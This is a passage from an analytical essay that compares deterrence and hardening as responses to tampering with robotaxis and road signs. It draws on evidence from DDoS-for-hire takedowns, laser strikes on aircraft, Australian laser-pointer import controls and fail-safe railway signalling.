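Nearly all these measures address signs that people steal, break or visibly deface. The bolts don't stop anyone from adding a sticker that changes how software reads a sign, and film makes the sticker easier to remove only once somebody decides to remove it. Drivers have a reason to report a stop sign they find on the ground, but they probably won't report a readable one with some graffiti on it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attack may last longer if people are less likely to notice it.

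But obvious faults can also last a long time, as El Monte discovered. Cars may also be better than people at reporting subtle ones. If a robotaxi's map shows a stop sign that its cameras no longer recognise, the company has evidence that something is wrong and can send someone to look. Checking against the map would help more with hidden signs than with false ones.

The comparison with human drivers is also weaker when a whole fleet shares a flaw, since human drivers do not all make the same mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues argue that a pattern may not work on a deployed system, and the tests on commercial cars mostly support this. Human drivers also share some weaknesses, since a missing stop sign can mislead almost anyone who doesn't know the junction. But unlike human drivers, a fleet can be fixed with a firmware update once the company finds out about the trick.

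A more serious difference is that human drivers use context. Another reader of Schneier's post observed that every octagonal sign in the United States is a stop sign, whatever is printed on it, and that a five-year-old would not mistake one for a speed limit sign. A driver can also infer from the layout of a junction, or from how other cars behave, that a sign is missing.

Machines also have some context to draw on. A Tesla owner wrote under the same post that his dashboard had shown the correct speed limit at the usual place when ice completely covered the sign, which he attributed to the car's stored record of sign locations. Lidar and radar can detect a truck approaching from the side at night. People's understanding of a scene does not reliably protect them either, since human drivers were at the wheel in the crashes that the manual lists. But these points apply best to missing signs.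 Planted text exploits a machine's difficulty in judging who has the authority to give it orders. People can also fall for false authority, such as someone in a reflective vest waving them down the wrong street, but few would drive at an obstacle because of an instruction to proceed written on a piece of paper.

Motives can also differ. The Iowa students wanted a souvenir and had nothing against the drivers who needed the sign, but some people resent robotaxis and have smashed or burned them. The comic's point that most people aren't murderers does little to rule out someone who wants to stop an empty car and doesn't expect anyone to get hurt.

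People who are hostile to the cars may still not alter signs. Eggs, cones and fire are easier to use and have a result the attacker can see at once, while a pattern on a sign might have no effect for weeks. Most people who dislike robotaxis would presumably also hesitate to cause a collision. A sign that only machines misread could weaken that hesitation because it seems not to endanger human drivers, although a robotaxi that runs a stop sign can still hit one.

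## When does the threat of punishment work, and when is it better to change the situation?

The judge in the Florida stop-sign case imposed 30-year sentences, but anyone thinking of stealing a sign elsewhere could still expect to get away with it. Economists estimate how strongly such a threat deters people by multiplying the size of the punishment by its likelihood.

### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the approach in 1968. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, proposed to explain crime with the same analysis of choice that economists apply to everything else, without special theories about criminals' psychology. A person weighs what they would gain from an offence against the expected penalty:

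- expected penalty = chance of punishment × size of punishment

A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine both carry an expected penalty of $100. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs the state almost nothing, the best policy in the simplest version of the model is to catch few people and punish them heavily. Becker recognised an exception for people who enjoy risk, because a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a harsher sentence.

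Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that Becker wanted to find the amount of crime that minimises society's total loss, counting both the harm crime does and the expense of fighting it. That amount is rarely zero. Posting an officer at every stop sign, for example, would cost a city far more than it saved.

Suppose a tamperer has a 1% chance of going to prison for five years, the US federal maximum for aiming a laser at an aircraft. The expected penalty is 1% of five years, or about 18 days. If lawmakers double the maximum and judges impose it in full, the expected penalty rises by 18 days. Doubling the chance of prison to 2% adds the same 18 days. But few offenders will know that the maximum has changed, while they may well notice a new camera or hear that police have arrested a friend.

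Research since Becker has mostly found that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), published by the US Justice Department's research agency, the NIJ, summarises a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. It describes the certainty of being caught as a "vastly more powerful" deterrent than the punishment. In *Deterrence*, Nagin later refined the principle, saying that the certainty of apprehension deters people, rather than the severity of the punishment. Studies of policing support this, since crime tends to fall when more police are present, while the evidence that long sentences deter is much weaker. The speed of punishment seems to matter less than certainty but more than severity.

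Catching the culprit is only one of several steps that lead to punishment. If people noticed one altered sign in five, police identified the culprit in a tenth of those cases, and courts convicted half of the people identified, 1% of alterations would lead to a conviction. Without any new law, a robotaxi company could raise the first figure by reporting every sign its cars fail to recognise, and street cameras could raise the second. An arrest is also unpleasant in itself, especially for a teenager whose parents find out, so the prospect of one can deter people even when the sentence is light.

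The severity of punishment still matters somewhat, because light sentences can make police less willing to pursue a case, as with Iowa's sign thieves, and so make punishment less certain.

### People who are hard to deter

Perceived risk deters people, and it may be very different from the real risk. Exploring the Problem Space (2022), a blog that quotes Nagin's 2013 review, reports that people who have never offended, or have only just started, think punishment is more likely than experienced offenders do. Each time offenders escape punishment, the next offence seems safer to them, so someone who has repeatedly egged robotaxis without being arrested probably worries less about doing it again.

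Impulsive people may not think about the risk of punishment at all. Someone who puts a cone on a car's bonnet on the way home from a bar is unlikely to consider a sentence that a court might impose months later. Changing what they can reach at that moment is more likely to help.

Children are hard to deter for similar reasons, and the law usually treats them more leniently. Police face this problem with denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that law enforcement agencies believe most customers of websites selling these attacks are minors. The agencies therefore tend to prosecute the sellers and try to steer the customers away.

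Many of those customers also wrongly believe the attacks are legal. Longer sentences cannot deter someone who doesn't know they are committing a crime, although a warning might. The same problem arises with tampering when officials disagree about whether it is illegal, as they did over the eggs in Denver.

People with a political cause may accept the risk of punishment or even welcome the publicity. In July 2025 an international police operation disrupted NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that organises denial-of-service attacks. *Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks* (Álvarez, 2025) describes such campaigns as a way to put pressure on whole countries. *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us*, by the security company CSIS, reports repeated attacks on Denmark and Greenland linked to the group's network and expects similar ones to recur. However, Vu and colleagues note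 that volunteers who join in cyberattacks during armed conflicts can lose interest without any arrests.

The last group is people the local police can't reach. Tamperers, unlike hackers, have to be physically present, but someone abroad can design a pattern or find wording that misleads a robot, then publish it for others to print.

### Changing the setting

Situational crime prevention doesn't require anyone to change an offender's character or beliefs. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, contrast it with efforts to change people's tendency to offend, and note that its supporters consider it quicker and cheaper. The criminologist Ronald Clarke developed the approach from 1980 onwards. He and his colleagues came to sort its techniques into five groups, each of which has a use against tampering:

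- Increase the effort: enclose a delivery robot's sensors in a cover that needs a special tool to open.
- Increase the risk: light the places where robotaxis wait, and make it obvious that their cameras are recording.
- Reduce the reward: have a remote operator quickly steer the car around a cone, so that there is little to film.
- Reduce provocation: stop empty cars from honking or queuing outside people's homes at night.
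- Remove excuses: put a notice on the robot stating that it is an offence to obstruct it, if that is true.

The second group overlaps with deterrence, because a visible camera works by making people expect to be caught. The fourth may matter more for robotaxis than for road signs, which few people resent.

Some changes to the setting don't work, so even measures that sound sensible need testing. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Laura Dugan and colleagues of aeroplane hijackings from 1931 to 2003. The study found that metal detectors and stronger enforcement reduced hijackings significantly, but tighter screening of baggage and customers did not.

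### Does the offending move elsewhere?

A common objection to situational measures is that they displace crime. If a city protects its stop signs, vandals might move to the next city, or switch from stickers to eggs. *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures, which included 574 separate checks for displacement. Displacement appeared in 26% of the checks. In 27%, crime also fell outside the area or type of offence that the measure covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. This may be because offenders don't know exactly where the new measure ends.

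The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the percentages as a general guide. Its *Appendix A* explains that the 102 evaluations came from a collection of more than 200, and that the rest did not examine displacement or diffusion. Two reviewers independently judged whether each result was "consistent with" either effect, a weaker finding than showing that the effect occurred. Several checks could also come from the same project.

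A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, reached a similar conclusion about measures covering larger areas, where offenders would have to travel further to avoid them. It covers 43 studies from 33 publications and reports that displacement was uncommon. When displacement does occur, it usually cancels only part of the gain.

These findings should apply to some kinds of tampering better than others. A student who wants a particular sign for a bedroom wall will not get the same satisfaction from blocking a robotaxi. Someone who hates robotaxis has more alternatives, and may block the cars with cones if altered signs stop working. That can still be an improvement, because a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one that runs a stop sign, but it would be worse if the person started setting cars on fire instead.

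### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

Denial-of-service attacks resemble cheap tampering in that they need little money or skill, many of the offenders are young, and most attacks are a nuisance rather than a disaster. They are much easier to count than tampering because researchers run decoy servers that record them. The decoys imitate the badly configured machines that attackers use to amplify their traffic.

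Websites called booters sell the attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. An attack often lasts only five to ten minutes, which is enough to force an opponent out of an online game. Teenagers have also used booters to disrupt school exams.

Collier and colleagues modelled weekly attack numbers from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and school holidays. They found five periods when attacks fell significantly below the expected level, and they matched each period to a police action or similar event. Vu and colleagues used four datasets to study two larger operations in 2022 and 2023. The table combines their results.

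| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a hacking forum closes its booter market | −30% | 13 weeks |
| December 2017: sentencing in a case about the booter vDOS | −24% | 3 weeks |
| April 2018: police seize Webstresser, then the biggest booter | −21% | 3 weeks |
| October 2018: sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions | −40% | 8 weeks |
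| December 2018: FBI seizes 15 web domains and announces three arrests | −32% | 10 weeks |
| December 2022: police seize 49 domains | −20% to −40% | About 6 weeks at most |
| May 2023: police seize 13 more | No clear effect | None |

The court cases had no consistent effect. In April 2017 a British court sentenced the 19-year-old operator of another booter to two years, but Collier and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks afterwards. The 40% fall in October 2018 varied widely between countries, and other disruptions happened around the same time. Some of the matches between falls and causes could also be coincidences, because the researchers looked for the falls first and then for the causes.

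The longest fall followed a change to the situation, when the forum's owner removed its booter section after a phone call from an FBI agent. This made sellers harder to find and left customers without a place to compare them. However, police had arrested several alleged operators in the weeks before, so fear of arrest may have contributed.

Enforcement can also provoke offenders. After police seized Webstresser, attacks fell by 24% in the United States and 29% in Germany, but attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues attribute the rise to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. There was no significant change in Russia, which they think reflects its approach to extradition.

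The 2022 operation was much larger than any before it and took about half of all active booters offline. Of the 48 that lost their domains, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most used almost the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. They attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than before, but the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, presumably because customers found other sellers or methods. The operation's effect may be smaller than it appears in the table, since attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. All 11 booters seized in 2023 returned.

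The drop in attacks was temporary. Vu and colleagues write that attacks recovered about as quickly in 2022 as in 2018, although Collier and colleagues put the 2018 effect at ten weeks. Attitudes may have changed more gradually. In forum discussions from 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest than five years earlier and much less belief that booters were legal. Britain's National Crime Agency had encouraged that fear by setting up fake booters that let people register and then warned them about the law.

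Warning advertisements produced one of the most promising results. From December 2017 to June 2018 the agency paid Google to show warnings to people in Britain who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets had risen throughout 2017 but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. Attacks on British targets began rising again a few months after the advertisements ended. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues think it worked by correcting the belief that the attacks were harmless and legal, rather than by changing how people judged their risk. Clarke would class this as removing an excuse.

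Other countries did not reliably repeat this success. Moneva and Leukfeldt evaluated seven campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022, comparing each with countries that had no advertisements. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks rose by 30% during a Dutch campaign and fell by 36% during a Portuguese one. The researchers point out that British police had also been visiting suspected customers at home, so the visits may partly explain the earlier result. All the British advertisements carried legal warnings, whereas some of the later ones appealed to players' consideration for each other.

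Police have continued with both approaches. In April 2026, 21 countries took part in an operation that led to four arrests, the takedown of 53 domains and more than 75,000 warning emails and letters, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that seized databases held details of more than three million accounts, or about forty for every warning sent. Customers do little to hide, since Vu and colleagues found that only about 2% of visits to seized booters came through a public proxy. Police could probably identify many more customers, but they would have to process thousands of minor cases, many involving children.

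Sellers face a greater risk of arrest, but some carry on. Prosecutors said in the US Department of Justice's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown* that several administrators arrested in Poland had run sites seized in earlier operations. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department seized the NightmareStresser booter in September 2026, four years after taking another of its domains. Over eight years the department had charged 12 people and seized more than 100 domains.

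Police would have even less to seize in a campaign against physical tampering, because anyone can get an egg or a traffic cone, whereas thousands of booter customers depend on a few services. The advertisements would be easier to adapt, at least for people who look up a trick before trying it. Websites can also be hardened against denial-of-service attacks. Companies such as Cloudflare filter hostile traffic before it reaches a site, which makes the most common booter attacks less effective whether or not police catch the attacker.

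### Attempts, successes and losses

Deterrence and hardening reduce harm in different ways, and a simple identity makes it possible to compare them:

- yearly harm = attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year to tamper with a fleet, 20% succeed, and each success costs $5,000. The yearly harm is 1,000 × 0.2 × $5,000, or $1 million. Halving either the number of attempts or the success rate would save $500,000 a year, so the choice between them depends on which costs less and which is more likely to last.

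Suppose somebody discovers a shared flaw and the success rate rises to 90%. With the same number of attempts, yearly harm rises to $4.5 million. Deterrence alone would have to cut attempts by 78%, from 1,000 to about 222, to bring harm back to $1 million. None of the operations against booters came close to that. The FBI's action in December 2018 cut attacks by 32% for ten weeks, which is about 6% of a year's attacks if they are spread evenly and the effect then disappears.

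The number of attempts is also a poor measure of harm when the other two terms are changing. In *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control*, Woollacott (2026) reported in September that denial-of-service attacks might be declining in number but were becoming more intense, as attackers used larger networks of hijacked machines.

The three terms affect one another. A trick that works nine times in ten will attract imitators, so a shared flaw could increase attempts as well as successes. Hardening may reduce attempts by making tampering less rewarding. A safe fallback can raise the success rate while lowering the average loss. If cars stop more readily, the share of attempts that disrupt them might double to 40%, but if fewer crashes reduce the average loss to $1,000, yearly harm falls from $1 million to $400,000.

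A single rare disaster can also account for most of the average loss. If 999 incidents cost $100 each and one crash costs $5 million, the average is about $5,100. Preventing half of the minor incidents would save less than $50,000, while preventing the crash would save $5 million. Deterrence that discourages pranksters but not the few people who want a collision would therefore reduce losses by a smaller percentage than it reduces attempts.

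The harm also depends on how long a flaw takes to repair. In the example, if the company restores the 20% success rate after one month, the year's harm is about $1.3 million instead of $4.5 million. If the repair takes five months, the harm is about $2.5 million.

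## Have prosecutions reduced laser strikes on aircraft?

Aiming a laser pointer at an aircraft has been a specific federal crime in the United States since 2012, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Pilots still reported more laser strikes in 2025 than in any year before 2023. Reports have been falling since 2023, but it is hard to credit prosecutions with the fall because authorities identify a suspect in only about 1% of reported strikes.

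### Why lasers are a close comparison

Laser pointers are cheap and need no skill. The beam can light up a cockpit more than a mile away, and the person holding the pointer can put it away before anyone comes looking. The strike overwhelms a sensor, in this case the pilot's eye. Stacy Holland, a police pilot in Texas, told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a beam as wide as a pencil eraser on the ground might be the size of a pumpkin at 2,000 feet. The glass in a helicopter then scatters the light around the cockpit. The pilot may experience glare, temporary blindness or an afterimage, all of which are worse at night, when the eyes have adapted to the dark.

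At night, human eyes are much more sensitive to green light than to red, which is something like a shared flaw. Over 90% of strikes with handheld lasers use green ones, according to *Aviation Safety* (2022), a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies.

A pilot hit by a laser knows immediately that something is wrong, but a car may misread an altered sign without warning. Laser offenders also ought to be easier to catch than people who alter signs, because they have to be there for every strike.

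Most people who point lasers at aircraft probably don't want a crash. Montana Alexander, an FAA investigations supervisor, says the offenders in Texas cases are often men in their 30s or 40s, and that alcohol or drugs are frequently involved. Others are younger men who have just bought or been given a laser pointer and want to see what it can do. Neither group seems likely to think about a prison sentence before pointing the laser.

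### The American and British laws

The 2012 law covers anyone who knowingly aims a laser at an aircraft or into its flight path. A court can impose a prison term, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. States also have their own offences.

The FAA can also impose civil fines, and these cases are easier to prove because the agency has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, and carelessness is enough. According to FAA guidance, the maximum is $11,000 per violation, and the agency has fined people up to $30,800 for multiple strikes. GAO reports a higher maximum, which Congress set at $25,000 in 2016 and which inflation adjustments had raised to $26,929 by 2021.

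The UK's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018* makes it an offence to shine a laser towards a moving vehicle if the beam dazzles or distracts the person controlling it, or is likely to. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and an unlimited fine. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant meant to endanger anyone. The government said in *New measures to tackle the misuse of lasers gain Royal Assent* that this would make prosecutions easier and quicker. Defendants can argue that they had a reasonable excuse, or that they did not mean to shine the laser towards the vehicle and took all reasonable precautions to avoid doing so.

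The British law also covers cars, boats and trains. British Transport Police recorded 466 laser incidents against trains between April 2011 and October 2016, according to *Laser/aircraft illumination statistics*, a compilation by the website LaserPointerSafety. But the offence depends on dazzling or distracting "a person with control of the vehicle", so it may not apply to someone who blinds the cameras of an empty robotaxi.

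### What pilots have reported

The table shows how many strikes pilots reported to the FAA each year. The 2025 figure comes from the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). It replaced an earlier part-year count of 10,121.

| Year | Reported strikes | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7,398 | – |
| 2017 | 6,754 | −9% |
| 2018 | 5,663 | −16% |
| 2019 | 6,136 | +8% |
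| 2020 | 6,852 | +12% |
| 2021 | 9,723 | +42% |
| 2022 | 9,457 | −3% |
| 2023 | 13,304 | +41% |
| 2024 | 12,840 | −3% |
| 2025 | 10,994 | −14% |

Pilots reported 4,470 strikes from January to July 2026, 24% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to AirPro News' *FAA Reports 24% Drop in Laser Strikes on Aircraft in 2026* (2026). If reports fall by the same proportion for the rest of the year, the 2026 total will be about 8,400, which would be 37% below the 2023 record but still higher than in any year from 2016 to 2020.

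The maximum prison sentence was five years throughout this period, so it can't explain why reports more than doubled between 2018 and 2023 or why they have fallen since. A change in the chance of punishment could in principle explain both, but that chance has been very small.

### The chance of being caught

GAO compared strike reports with FAA and Justice Department records from July 2016 to September 2020.

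| Outcome | Number | Rate per reported strike |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes reported | About 27,000 | – |
| Suspects identified | 232 | 1 in 116 |
| People fined by the FAA | 70 | 1 in 386 |
| People prosecuted in federal court | 44 | 1 in 614 |
| People convicted | 40 | 1 in 675 |
| People sent to prison | 15 | 1 in 1,800 |

The prison terms ranged from three to 51 months. Even if all 15 people had received 51 months, the expected penalty would have been less than one day in prison per reported strike. The expected fine was also small. The FAA's administrator said in September 2021 that the agency had issued over $600,000 in laser fines since 2016. Pilots reported roughly 40,000 strikes in that time, so the average was about $15 a strike.

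These rates are per strike, so they understate the chance that someone who aims at many aircraft will eventually be punished. If each strike carried an independent 1-in-116 chance of identification, someone who made 20 strikes would have about a 16% chance of being identified. The federal figures may also miss people whom states prosecuted. But pilots don't report every strike, which lowers the true chance per strike.

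The 2012 law does not seem to have made offenders easier to catch. The journalist Cyrus Farivar counted 134 arrests from 2005 to 2013, when pilots reported 17,725 strikes, or about one arrest for every 132 reports. That is close to GAO's rate for identified suspects in later years, although identifying a suspect is not the same as arresting one.

Police told GAO that finding the person responsible is the hardest part of a case, because strikes nearly always happen at night, the device is easy to hide, and the search area can be very large. Pilot questionnaires also give investigators little help. The FAA asks pilots to complete one after a strike, but it received only 956 for the 8,221 strikes reported in the year to May 2021. The form was five pages long, and the agency did not routinely pass the answers to local police.

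Identifying a suspect doesn't always lead to a penalty. The FAA had taken no action against 133 of the 232 people identified. The reason was a lack of evidence in 37 of those cases and the agency's two-year limit in 17. Cases can also take years. In one civil case, a judge issued an order in December 2020 for a strike in June 2012.

The chance of being caught depends heavily on the target. An airliner has to continue to its destination, but a police helicopter can hover, film the suspect and direct officers on the ground. The FAA says helicopter crews identify the offender in 95% of its cases, and GAO reports that the overwhelming majority of identified suspects had aimed at police or media aircraft. Yet only 10.5% of the strikes reported in 2020 were on helicopters. If that proportion held throughout GAO's period, and nine in ten of the 232 identified suspects had aimed at a helicopter,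 the chance of identification would be about 7% for a strike on a helicopter and about 0.1% for a strike on any other aircraft.

A police plane's crew can help officers on the ground find the source of a laser. In June 2026 a laser hit a Nebraska State Patrol aircraft over Lincoln. According to Little Apple Post's *2 jailed after laser strike on State Patrol aircraft* (2026), the crew traced the beam and directed city police to its source, where they found two people with a laser. Police arrested both on drug charges and cited one for attempted assault on an officer.

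### Rewards and local campaigns

In 2014 the FBI tried to find more suspects by offering up to $10,000 for a tip that led to an arrest, first for 60 days in 12 metropolitan areas and then for 90 days nationwide. Billboards and public announcements warned people that aiming a laser at an aircraft was a crime. An FBI official told GAO that nobody claimed a reward. That may be because the only witnesses are often the offender's friends.

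The advertising might have deterred people even though the rewards did not lead to any offenders. GAO's account does not compare the 12 areas with cities outside the programme, so any fall in strikes there could have had other causes. Nationally, reports rose from about 4,000 in 2014 to more than 7,000 in 2015. An FAA manager later attributed about half the increase to pilots' greater awareness of the need to report strikes. Even on that estimate, actual strikes would have risen by more than a third.

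FAA officials describe a more successful effort in Huntsville, Alabama, where strikes surged in 2015. An FAA official and local police visited several neighbourhoods, handed out brochures and explained the danger and the law. They identified no suspect, but the FAA officials say strikes decreased immediately. Surges often end on their own, so the visits may have had no effect. But if one or two people were responsible, hearing that police were asking questions nearby could have been enough to stop them.

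### Did enforcement cause the fall since 2023?

The FAA attributes the recent decline to pilots' reports, which show the agency where to work with communities and police. It has 25 agents who assist law enforcement across the country. They identify the three areas with the most strikes in each region and encourage police and air traffic controllers there to respond faster. This should deter strikes because it increases the chance of being caught.

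However, the FAA's announcement for 2025 gives no number of arrests or prosecutions and does not compare these areas with similar places that received less attention. Areas chosen because their numbers are unusually high will often improve anyway. The changes also varied by state. Between 2024 and 2025, reports fell by 34% in Tennessee, 25% in Texas and 12% in California, but hardly changed in Illinois and rose by 4% in Arizona (2024 figures from the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Continue to be Dangerously High*, 2025). The state police's aircraft, which the FAA singles out for praise, might explain the fall in Texas, but not the larger fall in Tennessee.

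It is also uncertain how closely reports follow the true number of strikes. Anecdotal accounts from about 2017 onwards describe pilots reporting only the more worrying incidents, which might explain some of the low figures around that time. Sudden public interest can increase the number of reports. During a scare over mysterious drones in December 2024, pilots reported 123 strikes nationwide in one day, compared with an average of about 30 a night, according to WHDH's *FAA says pilot reported laser strikes are up dramatically*. Reports in New Jersey were 269% higher than a year earlier. Some people may have been aiming lasers at what they thought were drones, and pilots may have been paying more attention.

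Passenger and cargo flights fell by 38% in 2020, during the pandemic, but reported laser strikes rose. LaserPointerSafety calculates that the rate rose from 599 to 1,063 strikes per million flights. Its flight count leaves out police and rescue helicopters, so the true rate is uncertain, but this omission can't explain the rise in total reports. Either more people were aiming lasers or pilots were reporting a larger share of strikes.

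None of this proves that prosecutions have no effect. FAA officials and aviation groups told GAO that lasers had become cheaper, easier to buy and more powerful. Strikes might have risen even faster if nobody had gone to prison for them. National totals can't show whether they would have, so researchers would need to compare places with different arrest rates.

### Restricting the lasers themselves

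Australia had already made it a specific offence to aim a laser at an aircraft, with up to two years in prison, but incidents continued. After coordinated strikes at Sydney's airport in March 2008, the government restricted imports of laser pointers stronger than one milliwatt from July. Most states also restricted possession. *Laser focus on illegal imports*, from the country's radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, explains that the limit was set at one milliwatt because the blink reflex can protect the eye up to that power.

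The Australian Customs and Border Protection Service's *Post Implementation Review* (2012) compared the number of incidents with the number of prohibited pointers found at the border.

| Financial year | Laser incidents | Pointers detected at the border |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–08, before the restriction | 648 | – |
| 2008–09 | 370 | 12,457 |
| 2009–10 | 596 | 22,051 |
| 2010–11 | 828 | 36,544 |

Incidents fell by 43% in the first year, but within three years they were 28% above the level before the restriction. Publicity or the end of the coordinated strikes may have contributed to the first-year drop. The agency found no significant reduction overall but recommended keeping the restriction, arguing that the country already had many pointers in circulation and that lifting the controls would add more.

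The controls also let many illegal pointers through. MIT Technology Review's *The Worrying Failure Of Australia’s Ban On High-Power Laser Pointers* (2014) describes how Trevor Wheatley, a laser researcher at the University of New South Wales, ordered 44 pointers that online sellers advertised as one milliwatt or less. Customs intercepted three and kept the two that were over the limit, and another never arrived. Of the 41 that reached Wheatley, 39 were over the limit, one of them by a factor of 112. Most cost less than 20 Australian dollars, while the only one that fully performed as claimed cost more than 80.

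Wheatley thought the ban might have made pointers more dangerous, because sellers responded by labelling strong lasers as safe ones. *Australia* (2013), a summary of the study, reports that a buyer who wanted a harmless pointer was more likely than not to get a hazardous one. Wheatley estimated that as many as half a million pointers entered the country in 2012, many times the number that customs had been finding each year.

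Incidents eventually fell, to 502 in 2015 and 541 in 2017, although these later counts come from a different compilation. The restrictions may have helped in the long run as old pointers broke or wore out. But Australia still had more strikes per person than the United States until 2015, and about the same rate for the next few years. Australian Aviation's *LifeFlight sounds alarm about laser strikes on helicopters* (2026) reported in September that one air-ambulance operator had suffered four strikes so far that year, compared with two in all of 2025.

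New Zealand's experience is similar. Anyone who carries a laser stronger than one milliwatt in public without a reasonable excuse can go to jail for up to three months. But *Laser strikes*, from the country's aviation regulator, the CAA, reports 261 strikes in the first nine months of 2024. There were 161 in all of 2017, a record at the time.

### Britain before and after the 2018 law

Reported strikes in Britain fell 48% before the new law existed, from a peak of 1,912 in 2011 to 989 in 2017, according to the House of Commons Library's *Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018*, a briefing for members of Parliament. In the United States, reports rose over the same years despite the new federal offence.

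The decline continued in the year the law changed. The UK's aviation regulator counted 775 strikes in 2018, 22% fewer than in 2017 (UK CAA, 2019). But the new offence came into force only on 10 July, and the fall was not much larger than the earlier trend would predict. The law also made suspects easier to convict without helping police find them. The improvement may since have stopped, at least for one group of targets. Asked in December 2023 about attacks on emergency-service aircraft, a transport minister said that the rate for helicopters was similar to 2019 and 2020 (Parallel Parliament, *Aircraft*, 2023).

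### Injuries and protection in the cockpit

American pilots reported 337 laser injuries between 2010 and the end of 2025. The FAA's running totals suggest that only nine of these were added in 2025, or about one for every 1,200 strikes. Most effects pass within seconds or minutes, although some pilots have blurred vision or pain for a couple of days. As of January 2024, LaserPointerSafety had no record of a proven permanent eye injury to a pilot.

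Serious incapacitation is also rare. An Australian study of 1,316 laser strikes on large transport aircraft from 2010 to 2014 found that pilots were incapacitated in 11 of them (0.8%), according to FlightGlobal. Neither GAO nor LaserPointerSafety found any aircraft accident that investigators had attributed to a laser. Disruption is more common. Helicopter crews sometimes abandon a rescue or police operation to look for the person with the laser, and Virgin Atlantic flights turned back after laser strikes in 2016 and 2021 because of a pilot's eyesight.

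Pilots have reported more than 90,000 laser strikes in the United States since the start of 2016, so the safety record has little to do with a shortage of attempts. Crews have managed to keep flying safely through the strikes, which is encouraging for hardening. But the strikes are not harmless, and a single airliner crash could cause more harm than all of the incidents so far.

Crews can reduce the danger by wearing glasses or visors that filter out the colours of common lasers. These worked well against glare, distraction and temporary blindness in the FAA's simulator tests, but no single pair blocks every colour. Blue lasers rose from 2.9% of reported strikes in 2016 to 11% in 2022, so a filter designed only for green light would now miss more strikes.

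Cost is one reason why few pilots use this equipment. Glasses typically cost $200 to $500 a pair, and one airline pilot told GAO that the company would need about 14,000 pairs, which would cost $2.8 million to $7 million before any bulk discount. The glasses can also be hazardous. A 2019 FAA study found that they could change how pilots see signal lights, for example by making a white light look yellow or red. A police helicopter pilot told GAO that they made it harder to judge the distance to power lines, and that some colleagues refused to fly with them. Pilots who wear the glasses on every night flight face these problems each time, but benefit only during a strike.

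A laser filter on the windscreen would spare pilots from wearing protective eyewear. Manufacturers were developing a suitable film when GAO reported in 2022, but they would need FAA certification to sell it for use on aircraft. The FAA had no applications then.

Equipment that locates the source of a beam makes it more likely that police will find the offender. British police have used infrared cameras for this, and American police helicopters carry equipment for the same purpose. The main limitation is that the aircraft carrying the equipment has to be nearby, and it seldom is when somebody aims at an airliner. Fixed cameras around airports could overcome this limitation if they could trace a beam quickly enough for officers to reach the spot.

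Training is cheaper and works against any colour of laser. Pilots learn to look away, turn up the cockpit lights and hand control to the other pilot if necessary. When Holland was hit near the Mexican border, he turned the helicopter so that its tail blocked the beam. One pilots' group recommends that airlines provide such training at least every two years. In *GAO report says less than 1% of laser-aircraft incidents result in fines* (2022), LaserPointerSafety criticised GAO for not asking the FAA to make this training compulsory, and suggested exposing pilots to safe levels of simulated laser light. Training has limits, especially for a pilot flying alone, who may have to land before their sight has fully recovered.

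## What do prosecutions for railway interference show?

Unlike an aircraft whose pilot has been dazzled by a laser, a train can stop. Railway engineers have relied on this since the nineteenth century, designing signals so that most faults and most attempts at deception stop trains. Interference therefore usually causes a delay rather than a crash. Courts can still impose long sentences for interference, but police rarely identify the culprit. In a campaign against one railway in Washington State, prosecutors charged people over only one of at least 42 known incidents.

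### How a railway signal fails safe

A track circuit uses the rails to detect trains. A weak current runs through a section of track and powers a relay, an electrically operated switch that allows the signal to show clear. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay loses power and the signal changes to danger.

A broken rail, a cut wire or a dead battery also deprives the relay of power and so stops trains. Engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure shows a clear signal when the track is occupied or broken.

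In 1870, the American engineer William Robinson demonstrated an automatic railway signal that showed a clear track when no current flowed, so a broken wire could make an occupied track look empty. In 1872 he replaced it with a circuit that needed a continuous current to show clear, and signals around the world still use this principle.

Anything that imitates a train on such a circuit produces a red signal. To cause a collision, a saboteur would have to make an occupied track look empty, which is much harder. This can happen because the circuit depends on good contact between wheel and rail. In the 1990 Cowan rail disaster in Australia, sand on the rails broke that contact, and a wrongly clear signal let one train run into the back of another. In 1995, saboteurs near Palo Verde, Arizona, moved a rail and defeated the circuit that should have detected the break, so the driver got no warning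 and the train derailed.

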